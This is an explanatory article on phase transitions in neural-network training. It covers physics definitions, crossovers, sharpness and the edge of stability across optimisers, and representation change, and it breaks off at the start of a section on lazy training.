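# Phase transitions in the training of deep networks: how they are defined, detected and measured

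## What a phase transition means in physics and in network training

In deep learning, a phase transition is a stage of training at which a neural network passes from one regime to another, such as from changing quickly to changing slowly, or from memorising its examples to coping with new ones. The term comes from physics, where it covers the freezing of water and the loss of magnetism in hot iron. People who train networks apply it to a wide range of observations, sometimes using the physicists' conditions but often not. "Transition" alone is a looser term that doesn't imply those conditions are met.

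### Training a network

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of them and $f(x,\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, $\theta$ has roughly 270,000 entries, $x$ is a picture, and the output is a score for each class the picture might belong to. Training changes $\theta$ until the scores are good. To put a number on "good", researchers compute a loss. Each training example $i$ gets a penalty $\ell_i(\theta)$, small when the correct class scores high, and the loss is the average over all $n$ examples:

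$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction, in the space of all parameters, in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is too small, training crawls; if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can grow. (How large is too large depends on the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest-curving direction.)

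Computing the gradient over every example is slow, so in practice each step uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training set. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. Because the batches differ, the direction of each step is partly random. Image training adds more randomness through augmentation, which randomly flips or crops each picture before it enters the network. SGD noise is the combined randomness from batch order and augmentation. A computer generates this noise from a seed, so an experimenter can reproduce it exactly in a second run by using the same seed.

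The learning rate usually follows a schedule. Warm-up raises it from near zero over the first steps, and decay lowers it later. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-20 and a larger classifier, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) for 160 epochs. They started at a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 80 and 120. Loss curves tend to drop right after such a cut, so a sudden drop at epoch 80 is weak evidence of a phase transition unless the schedule has been ruled out as the cause.

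The sequence $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ is the trajectory of the run, and a saved copy of the network at one step is a checkpoint. Researchers rarely record every step. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained small networks for up to 40,000 steps and logged their measurements every 25 steps. In such a record, any change that takes fewer than 25 steps looks like a jump, even if it was gradual.

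### A magnet that loses its magnetism

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains the physics through the Ising model, a stripped-down magnet. Each site of a lattice carries a spin that is either +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins point the same way. At temperature $T$, the probability of a configuration $c$ with energy $H(c)$ is

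$$\rho(c)=\frac{e^{-H(c)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{c}e^{-H(c)/T}.$$

At low temperature the aligned, low-energy configurations dominate. At very high temperature all configurations are about equally likely, and the spins cancel out. The average spin, $m$, is the magnetisation.

When a magnet is warmed slowly with no magnetic field around it, its magnetisation shrinks, reaches zero at a critical temperature, and stays there. For a large two-dimensional square lattice whose neighbouring spins interact with strength $J$, that temperature is $T_c=2J/\ln(1+\sqrt2)$, about $2.27J$. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), which trains a network on snapshots of the Ising model, gives this formula. Temperature is the control parameter, which the experimenter varies, and magnetisation is the order parameter, whose value distinguishes the two phases.

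Because the magnetisation reaches zero without a jump, physicists call this transition continuous, or second-order. The same magnet also has a first-order transition below the critical temperature, where the magnetisation jumps from a positive value to a negative one as an external magnetic field changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines the distinction more formally using the free energy per site, which is $-(T/N)\ln Z$ for a system of $N$ sites as $N$ goes to infinity. At a first-order transition, the free energy has a kink, so its first derivative does not exist there. At a second-order transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not.

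The two kinds differ in whether they give any warning. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, set out the standard picture, which goes back to the physicist Lev Landau. The probability of seeing a value $m$ of the order parameter has the form

$$p(m)\propto e^{-\Lambda s(m)},$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the system and $s(m)$ is a landscape whose lowest point the system prefers. Take

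$$s(m)=\tfrac{r}{2}m^2+\tfrac{u}{4}m^4,\qquad u>0.$$

While $r$ is positive, the lowest point is at $m=0$. Once $r$ turns negative, two low points appear at $m=\pm\sqrt{-r/u}$ and move smoothly away from zero. At $r=0$ the valley floor is flat and $m$ fluctuates widely, so an observer could anticipate the transition. A first-order transition needs a landscape with two separate valleys. The favored state changes when the second valley becomes the deeper one, but the first is still a valley at that moment, so there may be no warning.

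### Why a strict jump needs an infinite system

For any finite magnet, $Z$ is a finite sum of positive exponentials, each of which varies smoothly with temperature and field. The sum and its logarithm are therefore smooth too, with no kinks or jumps. Kadanoff concludes that no finite system has a phase transition. Physicists took a while to accept this. He quotes an account of a 1937 meeting where the audience could not agree on whether a formula like the one for $Z$ could produce a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

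A finite system can come very close to a discontinuity. In an extreme case, $N$ spins are locked together so that they always flip as one block. In a field of strength $h$ (measured in units of temperature), their average magnetisation is $\tanh(Nh)$. With one spin, this rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as $h$ goes from −1 to 1. With a hundred spins, the same rise takes place between −0.01 and 0.01, and in the limit of infinite $N$ it becomes a vertical step. Hohm points out that a bucket of water holds something like $10^{25}$ molecules. That number is finite, but for every practical purpose the water's freezing is a discontinuity.

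*Less is Different* (2011), an essay in the philosophy of physics, acknowledges that this argument holds under widely applicable assumptions but is not a rigorous theorem. It also mentions efforts to build a theory of phase transitions in finite systems. Still, most physicists define a phase transition using the infinite limit, and claims about networks look weakest under that definition.

### Transition or crossover

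Physicists call a change a crossover if it is fast but would stay smooth however large the system became. On a single plot, a crossover can look just like a phase transition.

Lavie and colleagues trained one layer of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other words in a text, to copy the preceding token (a word or piece of a word). Their control parameter was the number of training examples. With the usual "softmax" form of attention, the loss fell abruptly at around 300 examples, where their theory gives a first-order transition. With a simplified linear form, a continuous transition came first, at a much smaller number of examples, and left the network attending to all tokens equally. The loss then stayed on a plateau before falling again, more slowly, as the network shifted to copying. This later fall reflects real learning and can look sharp in a finite experiment,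 but it is a crossover because, in their theory, nothing about it becomes discontinuous in the limit. They add that a formula for how long a change takes to arrive doesn't show that the change is a phase transition, since a crossover would have one too.

The usual way to distinguish a true phase transition from a crossover is to repeat the experiment at several system sizes. As the system grows, the curve of the order parameter keeps steepening and the peak in its fluctuations keeps rising at a true transition, while the steepness and peak height level off at a crossover. Bi and colleagues complain that machine-learning studies commonly skip this test and declare a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to a single run. The complaint seems fair, because both a transition and a crossover would produce an S-shaped curve at a single size.

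### What changes when the idea moves to training

The biggest change in applying the physics concept to training is that time usually takes the place of temperature. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) lists training time, learning rate and model scale as possible stand-ins for temperature, but these are very different things to vary. An experimenter can hold a magnet at a chosen temperature until it settles, measure it, and return to that temperature later to check the result. A network can't settle at step 3,000 in the same way, because any further training moves it past that step. Following a training run is therefore more like watching one bucket of water freeze than like mapping the conditions under which water is ice.

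A phase transition can be delayed. For example, water that cools undisturbed can stay liquid below 0 °C until something jolts it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. In this account, the network stays in a temporarily stable phase until noise moves it out. If that is right, the training step at which a single run makes the transition depends partly on chance.

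The probability formula for the magnet assumes a system that has settled into equilibrium, whereas training is a process far from equilibrium, according to *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026). Hong and Hong repeat a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" is therefore a metaphor when people apply it to deep learning. That may be slightly too strong, since physicists also study transitions far from equilibrium, but the definitions based on free energy do not carry over automatically. Theorists often avoid the difficulty by analysing the state a network would reach after unlimited training. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) mostly does this, because equilibrium is more tractable, and treats grokking and the benefits of stopping early as questions about dynamics.

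The last difference is that most experiments follow a network of one finite size, often in a single run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that grokking experiments usually have no infinite limit. Zhao would allow the term "phase transition" if the researcher names an order parameter, preferably something other than the test accuracy it is supposed to explain, and shows that the change sharpens as width, data or compute grows. Bi and colleagues would not accept width, because they consider a wider network a different model. They think a fair test enlarges the task while the network stays fixed. They trained networks to add numbers modulo a prime $p$ and used $p$ as the size. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the quantity that must be large is the length of the input sequence times a scaling factor. A network with millions of parameters is therefore not automatically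 a "large system" in the sense that makes transitions sharp. That depends on which quantity is taken as the system size $N$, and there is no agreed choice.

### Transitions over time, over a setting, over depth

Much of the work that uses the term looks for transitions as a setting is varied, not as training proceeds. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, added a penalty $\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which favours small parameters, and raised $\beta$ in small increments. At each value they trained the network until it stopped improving. On images of handwritten digits they saw five pronounced jumps in the error, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. This is close to what physicists do when they change a control parameter slowly and let the system settle at each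 value. But each point on the curve comes from the end of a training run, so the curve does not show what happens during one. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varies another setting, the step size, and locates a transition by comparing systems of several sizes.

Layers of the same network can also be in different regimes. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) describes a model whose central layers rearrange freely, like a liquid, while the layers near the input and output remain stuck far from equilibrium.

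The distinction is easy to lose with grokking, which is an event in time. Bi and colleagues tested for a transition over the fraction of all possible examples in the training set, using measurements from the final regime of each run. A sharp boundary in that fraction would not show that any single run changes abruptly. Hong and Hong studied change during training by tracking the words produced by a language model of 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. They reported a reorganisation early in training that the loss curve did not reveal, but they worked with one model size. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a continuous transition early in training and examines how it depends on model size. The change came sooner at larger learning rates, so the critical "time" is not a fixed number of steps.

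### Measuring at one step or across two

A point-wise measure is a number $q(\theta_t)$ computed from the network at one training step. Test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the network classifies correctly, is one such measure. Others are sharpness and the local learning coefficient, which describes how the loss behaves near $\theta_t$.

An interval-wise measure is a number $d(\theta_s,\theta_t)$ that compares the network at two steps. One example is the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs $x$ to which the two checkpoints assign different classes:

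$$d(\theta_s,\theta_t)=\Pr_x\big[f(x,\theta_s)\neq f(x,\theta_t)\big],$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted class. The two sorts of measure can come apart. Suppose a network has 90% test accuracy at step 5,000 and again at step 10,000. The accuracy curve is flat, but the checkpoints may disagree on anything from none of the test images to 20% of them, depending on whether they fail on the same ones. A variant disturbs a run at step $s$, lets the disturbed and undisturbed copies train on, and compares the two at step $t$. Zhou and colleagues favour interval-wise measures, on the ground that isolated snapshots miss how a property emerges or fades. The border between the two is a little blurred, because with a very short interval $d$ becomes a speed, and a speed can go on a plot against $t$ like any point-wise quantity.

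Evidence for a transition in network training falls into four groups, according to what researchers measure. Studies in the first group measure gradients, both the loss gradients that drive training and the gradients of the network's outputs, which determine how far a training step on one example changes the output on another. These studies report that the pattern of such influences changes quickly at first and then slowly. Studies in the second group measure curvature, using second derivatives of the loss, and typically find that sharpness rises and then levels off. In the third group, researchers study trajectories by copying a partly trained network, training the two copies with different SGD noise, and checking whether they end up in the same valley of the loss. Studies in the fourth group examine behaviour, such as the order in which a network learns concepts or whether it recovers from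 a period of training on corrupted data. Because this grouping doesn't take system size into account, it can't establish whether a reported change is a transition in the physicist's sense or a crossover.

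## Sharpness reaching the limit the optimiser can tolerate

Sharpness is unusual among the measures used to mark transitions in training because a short calculation gives its threshold in advance. If the loss surface curves too steeply for the optimiser's step size, the steps overshoot and training should diverge. In experiments, sharpness tends to rise to this threshold and then stay near it while the loss keeps falling.

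### The Hessian and the 2/η limit

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and the Hessian, $H(\theta)=\nabla^2L(\theta)$, lists how fast the gradient changes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters $i$ and $j$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature of the loss along $v$. The curvature is large across a narrow valley, close to zero along a flat floor and negative across a ridge. The sharpness is the largest curvature over all directions, which equals the largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$. The direction with that curvature is the top eigenvector.

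ResNet-20's Hessian would have about 73 billion entries, so researchers repeatedly multiply a vector by it instead of writing it out. This gradually turns the vector towards the top eigenvector.

To see where the limit comes from, take a loss with a single parameter, $f(x)=\tfrac12ax^2+bx+c$ with $a>0$. Its curvature is $a$ everywhere and its minimum is at $x^*=-b/a$. One step of gradient descent gives $x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta(ax_t+b)$, and subtracting $x^*$ from both sides leaves

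$$x_{t+1}-x^*=(1-\eta a)(x_t-x^*).$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta a$. The error shrinks when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive $a$ means $a<2/\eta$. At $a=2/\eta$ the factor is −1, and $x$ jumps between the same two points forever. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. At $\eta=0.09$, each step multiplies the error by $1-1.8=-0.8$, and ten steps reduce it to about 11% of its starting size. At $\eta=0.11$, the factor is $1-2.2=-1.2$, and ten steps increase the error to about six times its starting size.

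Their example also has a second direction, with curvature 1. The factors there are 0.91 and 0.89, so the error in that direction shrinks at both learning rates. The run at 0.11 diverges anyway, because one steep direction is enough. In a quadratic with many parameters, the error splits into separate components along the eigenvectors, each with its own eigenvalue in place of $a$. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the run is stable when the largest is below $2/\eta$. (A negative eigenvalue makes the factor greater than 1 at every learning rate, a complication that matters for language models.)

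Near any $\theta$, a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian approximates the network's loss, so a natural guess is that training fails once sharpness passes $2/\eta$.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues tested this guess with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient over the whole training set and so has no SGD noise. Their main example is a small fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With very small steps and a squared-error loss, sharpness rose throughout almost all of training, an effect they named progressive sharpening.

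At $\eta=0.01$ the limit is 200, and sharpness reached it partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, further each time, as in the quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. Unlike gradient descent on the quadratic, the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling, with ups and downs, while sharpness stayed at or just above the limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

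The pattern held for convolutional networks and for a transformer trained on text, among others. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous-time gradient descent, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At $\eta=0.16$, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. So for a network like this one, any learning rate a practitioner would choose leads to the edge of stability.

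The best evidence that sharpness levelled off at 200 because of the learning rate, and not because the network had no steeper regions left to reach, is an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues changed the rate partway through training. They trained at $\eta=2/200$ until sharpness levelled off, then cut the rate to $2/300$ at iteration 6,000, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability.

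They also changed the limit by adding momentum, which carries over a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step. The quadratic calculation gives a limit of $(2+2\mu)/\eta$ for the standard (Polyak) form and $(2+2\mu)/\big((1+2\mu)\eta\big)$ for Nesterov's variant. At $\mu=0.9$ these are $3.8/\eta$ and about $1.36/\eta$. In their runs, sharpness levelled off at the value given by each optimiser's formula, which is strong evidence that the limit is responsible.

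Sharpness usually drops near the end of training when the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Cohen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss formula, whose second derivative becomes small once the network scores the correct classes far above the others. A late fall in sharpness is therefore poor evidence of another transition.

How far sharpness rises also varies. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, list larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches as factors that make it rise further. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, but Yoo and colleagues saw signs that this may not hold for squared error and left width off their list.

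Why sharpness rises is still poorly understood. Yoo and colleagues reproduced the rise in a linear network with one neuron per layer and related it to the "difficulty" of the dataset, which is roughly how far the weights must move to fit the labels. They must move far when the labels depend on features that vary little between examples.

### How instability corrects itself

The quadratic approximation of the loss explains why the swings start but not why they stop. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) explains why they stop using the next term of the expansion, the cubic one.

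Let $x_t$ be the distance the parameters have moved along the top eigenvector since a reference point where sharpness was exactly $2/\eta$, and let $y_t$ be the amount by which sharpness now exceeds $2/\eta$. The constant $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises sharpness near that point, and the constant $\beta$ is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness there.

While $x_t$ is small, each step adds about $\eta\alpha$ to the sharpness. Once $y_t$ is positive, the factor from the quadratic calculation becomes $1-\eta(2/\eta+y_t)$, so

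$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,$$

and the swings grow exponentially. When they are large enough, the cubic term adds to the gradient a piece proportional to $x_t^2$ that points in the direction of rising sharpness. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so this piece pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. Because $x_t$ enters as a square, the push is the same on both sides of the valley. The change in sharpness at each step, divided by the learning rate, is then

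$$\frac{y_{t+1}-y_t}{\eta}\approx\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2.$$

When $|x_t|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the right-hand side is negative and sharpness starts to fall. Once it falls below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink. Once the swings have shrunk enough, ordinary descent raises sharpness again and the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues show that the equations can take the form of a predator–prey model. Averaged over many cycles, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below $2/\eta$.

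This explains the hovering well, but it assumes progressive sharpening ($\alpha$ has to be positive). It also assumes only one eigenvalue is near the limit, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw the next few eigenvalues climb and level off near $2/\eta$ too.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, object that such assumptions are hard to verify. They point to a proof that, in some very simple networks, the set of stable points on which the theory relies can fall into disconnected pieces. Their own model has three parameters and takes two numbers as input. One number varies widely but is irrelevant to the answer, while the other varies little but determines it. For this model they prove that sharpness climbs past $2/\eta$ and comes back down, and that the weight on the irrelevant number is the one that swings. The model is less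 realistic as a result. They have to clip that weight to keep it in range, and their general bounds only place sharpness between $1.5/\eta$ and $4.71/\eta$ after the early phase.

### Why mini-batches lower the plateau

Almost nobody trains with full batches. A year before Cohen and colleagues, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, had worked out a stability condition for SGD. They supposed that, along the top eigenvector, each training example contributes a quadratic with its own curvature. If $s^2$ is the variance of that curvature across the $n$ examples and $B$ is the batch size, SGD is stable along the eigenvector when

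$$(1-\eta\lambda_{\max})^2+\eta^2s^2\,\frac{n-B}{B(n-1)}\le1.$$

With $B=n$ the second term is zero and the condition becomes $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$. With smaller batches the second term is positive, so the limit on sharpness is lower. The break-even point is the first step, if any, at which the left side equals 1.

Checking the condition at every step took too much computation, so Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for its consequences. A simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached a maximum sharpness of 26.27 at $\eta=0.1$, where $2/\eta$ is 20, and 211.17 at $\eta=0.01$, where $2/\eta$ is 200. The peaks came early, close to 60% training accuracy. Both are higher than the condition permits, perhaps because the estimates used only a small subset of the training images, which tends to overstate the sharpness of the full set. Even so, the maximum sharpness clearly depends on the learning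 rate. Cohen and colleagues, however, saw no evidence that SGD stays at this limit throughout training, and in their own SGD runs sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that batch sharpness, rather than the sharpness of the full loss, is the right quantity to measure for SGD, because each step uses the gradient of one mini-batch. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In the paper's experiments, batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$, while the sharpness of the full loss generally stays lower.

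What holds the ordinary sharpness down? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, answer by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. Sharpness can hold steady on average only if the mean of $x_t^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$, as before. But noise now adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$ to that mean at every step. To cancel the addition, the factor $1+\eta y_t$ has to be a little below 1, so $y_t$ has to be negative on average. Balancing the two effects gives

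$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{2}{\eta}-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is inversely proportional to batch size, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\eta=0.01$, where $2/\eta$ is 200. In a fully connected network, sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the drop was much larger, from about 202 with full batches to 131 with batches of 50.

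In the fully connected network, the gap scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, compared with the theory's −1. The agreement is decent for a derivation that holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed and ignores correlations between $x_t$ and $y_t$. The predicted size of the gap is sensitive to how $\alpha$ is measured, so the experiments support the predicted scaling more than the predicted size.

### Measuring curvature in language models

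Until recently most of this evidence came from networks with around ten million parameters. Multiplying by the Hessian is slow, and it often doesn't work with the fast attention code that large-scale training depends on. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Suppose the optimiser is about to change the parameters by $-\eta\,\Delta\theta$. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest one at which this step would raise the loss,

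$$\eta_c=\inf\{\eta>0:\ L(\theta-\eta\,\Delta\theta)>L(\theta)\},$$

and the critical sharpness is $\lambda_c=2/\eta_c$.

A line search finds $\eta_c$. It starts from a guess and doubles or halves the learning rate until one value lowers the loss and another raises it. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them until the two ends are within about 6% of each other. Each trial needs only one forward pass to evaluate the loss, and five or six passes are usually enough if the guess comes from the previous measurement.

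The connection with the Hessian comes from the quadratic approximation. There the loss after a step equals the loss before it when $\eta=2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$, with

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top\nabla L}.$$

For plain gradient descent, $\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It can't exceed $\lambda_{\max}$, and it equals $\lambda_{\max}$ only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector.

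In full-batch runs on CIFAR-10, Kalra and colleagues saw ordinary sharpness climb steadily to the limit, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then rose abruptly to it. Whether such a run appears to have an abrupt transition therefore depends on which measure of curvature is used. At smaller batch sizes, both measures rose gradually from the start.

Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Write $P$ for the diagonal matrix of these estimates. The sharpness that counts is then the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, and Kalra and colleagues derive its limit as

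$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay, a steady shrinking of the parameters. The two corrections are very unequal. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.1$, weight decay changes 2,000 to 1,999.9, but a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the limit by 19.

In small GPT-style models, this sharpness fell during learning-rate warm-up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant and rose again when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness showed the same trends but stayed somewhat below the limit.

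Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It dropped quickly at first, then rose throughout pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and a second stage of 50 billion. This is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at that scale, but not that sharpness plateaus. The learning rate fell continuously after the first 2,000 steps, so the limit kept rising, and there is no obvious step at which sharpness reached it.

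### How common the edge of stability is

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. They used a simulation instead of comparing sharpness with $2/\eta$. At each checkpoint, they built the quadratic approximation of the loss for a sequence of batches, ran the optimiser on it at a range of learning rates, and recorded the lowest rate at which the parameters diverged. A run is at the edge of stability if this critical rate is close to the learning rate used in training. With full batches and plain gradient descent, this reduces to the original definition.

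They first had to deal with negative curvature, which makes optimisation of the quadratic diverge at any learning rate. They found it throughout language-model training. After warm-up, its magnitude was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature, a condition they named the edge of convexity. They added a penalty just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature, so that they could test for the other kind of instability separately.

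By this test, the edge of stability was common but far from universal. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, one group of runs stayed near the critical rate for much of the constant-rate phase. With small enough batches, the simulation stayed bounded at every learning rate tested after the early phase. Cutting the learning rate moved runs away from the edge of stability. After some cuts, the critical rate drifted back down and runs returned to the edge, but after large cuts they did not return before the run ended.

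Training can also continue beyond the limit. In runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged only a tenth of the rate in use. These runs finished, but with a higher loss.

The limit is harder to define for Muon, an optimiser now popular for language models. Muon takes the gradient of each weight matrix, keeps its directions and gives them all equal strength. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that when gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic reaches $\eta a=2$, a step leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses it. With Muon, these effects do not coincide.

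In models of 130 million parameters, training settled near balance, the point where an average step leaves the loss unchanged. A version of sharpness adapted to Muon also approached $2/\eta$, but later. Successive steps were far from reversing each other. The cosine between them, which is −1 for an exact reversal, had a median between −0.048 and −0.032. With momentum of 0.95, it was +0.712. In two small networks with a batch size of 512, successive steps began to oppose each other before the loss reached balance, but with a batch size of 4,096 they did so afterwards.

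Reaching that balance may not reveal much about the network. Chen and colleagues prove that, at a fixed learning rate and as long as the gradients don't shrink too fast, Muon's effective curvature can't stay a fixed distance below the balance point forever. If it did, the average step would keep lowering the loss until it fell below any floor. Any long run should therefore approach balance to some degree, whatever the network has learned.

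### What undergoes the transition

In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, break-even depended on both the parameters $\theta_t$ and the learning rate $\eta$, and more generally on both the network and its optimiser. Their plots show sharpness against the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, so 100 steps at 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.02 both count as time 1. For many of their networks, runs at different learning rates follow a single curve until each reaches its own sharpness limit. A run at 0.02 leaves the curve when sharpness reaches 100, while a run at 0.01 passes through almost the same parameters, on the same data, and stays on the curve until sharpness reaches 200. With small enough steps, a run never leaves the curve. Runs did not follow a single curve for their transformer or for a deep linear network.

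A checkpoint's parameters alone don't reveal whether its run was at the edge of stability; one also needs the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser's other settings. A magnet's transition also depends on an outside setting, its temperature, and physicists still treat it as a transition of the magnet. But an observer can tell an aligned magnet from a disordered one by looking at the spins alone.

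The learning-rate cut at iteration 6,000 shows this even more plainly, because it moved the run from the edge of stability to well inside the stable region before any parameter had changed. Chen and colleagues also halved or doubled the learning rate at a shared checkpoint, using Muon. The average step then lowered the loss in the halved run and raised it in the doubled run. Within 1,000 further steps, both runs of their 130-million-parameter model had drifted most of the way back to the balance between the two. When a schedule changes the learning rate continuously, there may be several steps at which sharpness reaches the limit, or none.

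This criterion is more rigorous than most in one respect, because its threshold is exact even with a single parameter and doesn't need the infinite system that a strict jump requires in physics. Mathematicians call this kind of change a bifurcation: the long-run behaviour of a repeated rule switches as some number crosses a value. Since a bifurcation doesn't need an infinite system, finding one in a network doesn't show that the network has a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

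When sharpness reaches the limit, gradient descent leaves the path that smaller steps would have followed and moves into flatter regions. In the experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues, a tenfold difference in learning rate produced an eightfold difference in peak sharpness. How much this matters to the finished network is unclear. Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from others, and Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with flatter solutions generalising better in some settings and worse in others.

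## How fast the network's representations change

Sharpness describes the loss around the current parameters but gives little information about which features of the data a network has learned to use. Other studies measure how quickly those features change. In small image classifiers, they change very fast for a few epochs and slowly after that, and many researchers have interpreted the slowdown as a transition between two modes of learning.

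### How training on one example affects another

When a network trains on one picture, its scores for other pictures change too, because the same parameters produce all of them. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) records the size of this effect for every pair of examples. To derive it, make the steps of gradient descent so small that the parameters move continuously, which theorists call gradient flow. For a network with a single output,

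$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j'\,\frac{\partial f(x_j,\theta)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\ell_j'$ is the derivative of example $j$'s penalty with respect to the output on that example. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x,\theta)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_\theta(x,x_j)\,\ell_j',\qquad K_\theta(x,x')=\frac{\partial f(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x',\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

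The values of $K_\theta$ for all pairs of training examples form the eNTK matrix. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the derivation is only three lines long, but the result looks hopeless to work with because it is a sum over every parameter, changes as the parameters change, and depends on their random starting values.

A tiny network shows what a change in the kernel means. Let $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $x$ and $w$ are pairs of numbers and $a$ is a single number. Its kernel is

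$$K(x,x')=(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+a^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

For the examples $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with $a=1$ and $w=(0,0)$ at the start, the kernel is 2 for each example with itself and 0 between them, so training on one leaves the output on the other unchanged. If training then moves $w$ to $(2,0)$, the network responds only to the first number, and the kernel values become 6 and 4. Because the examples have the same first number, training on one now also changes the output on the other.

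### Lazy training and feature learning

If the kernel stayed fixed, the network would behave like a linear model of its parameters,

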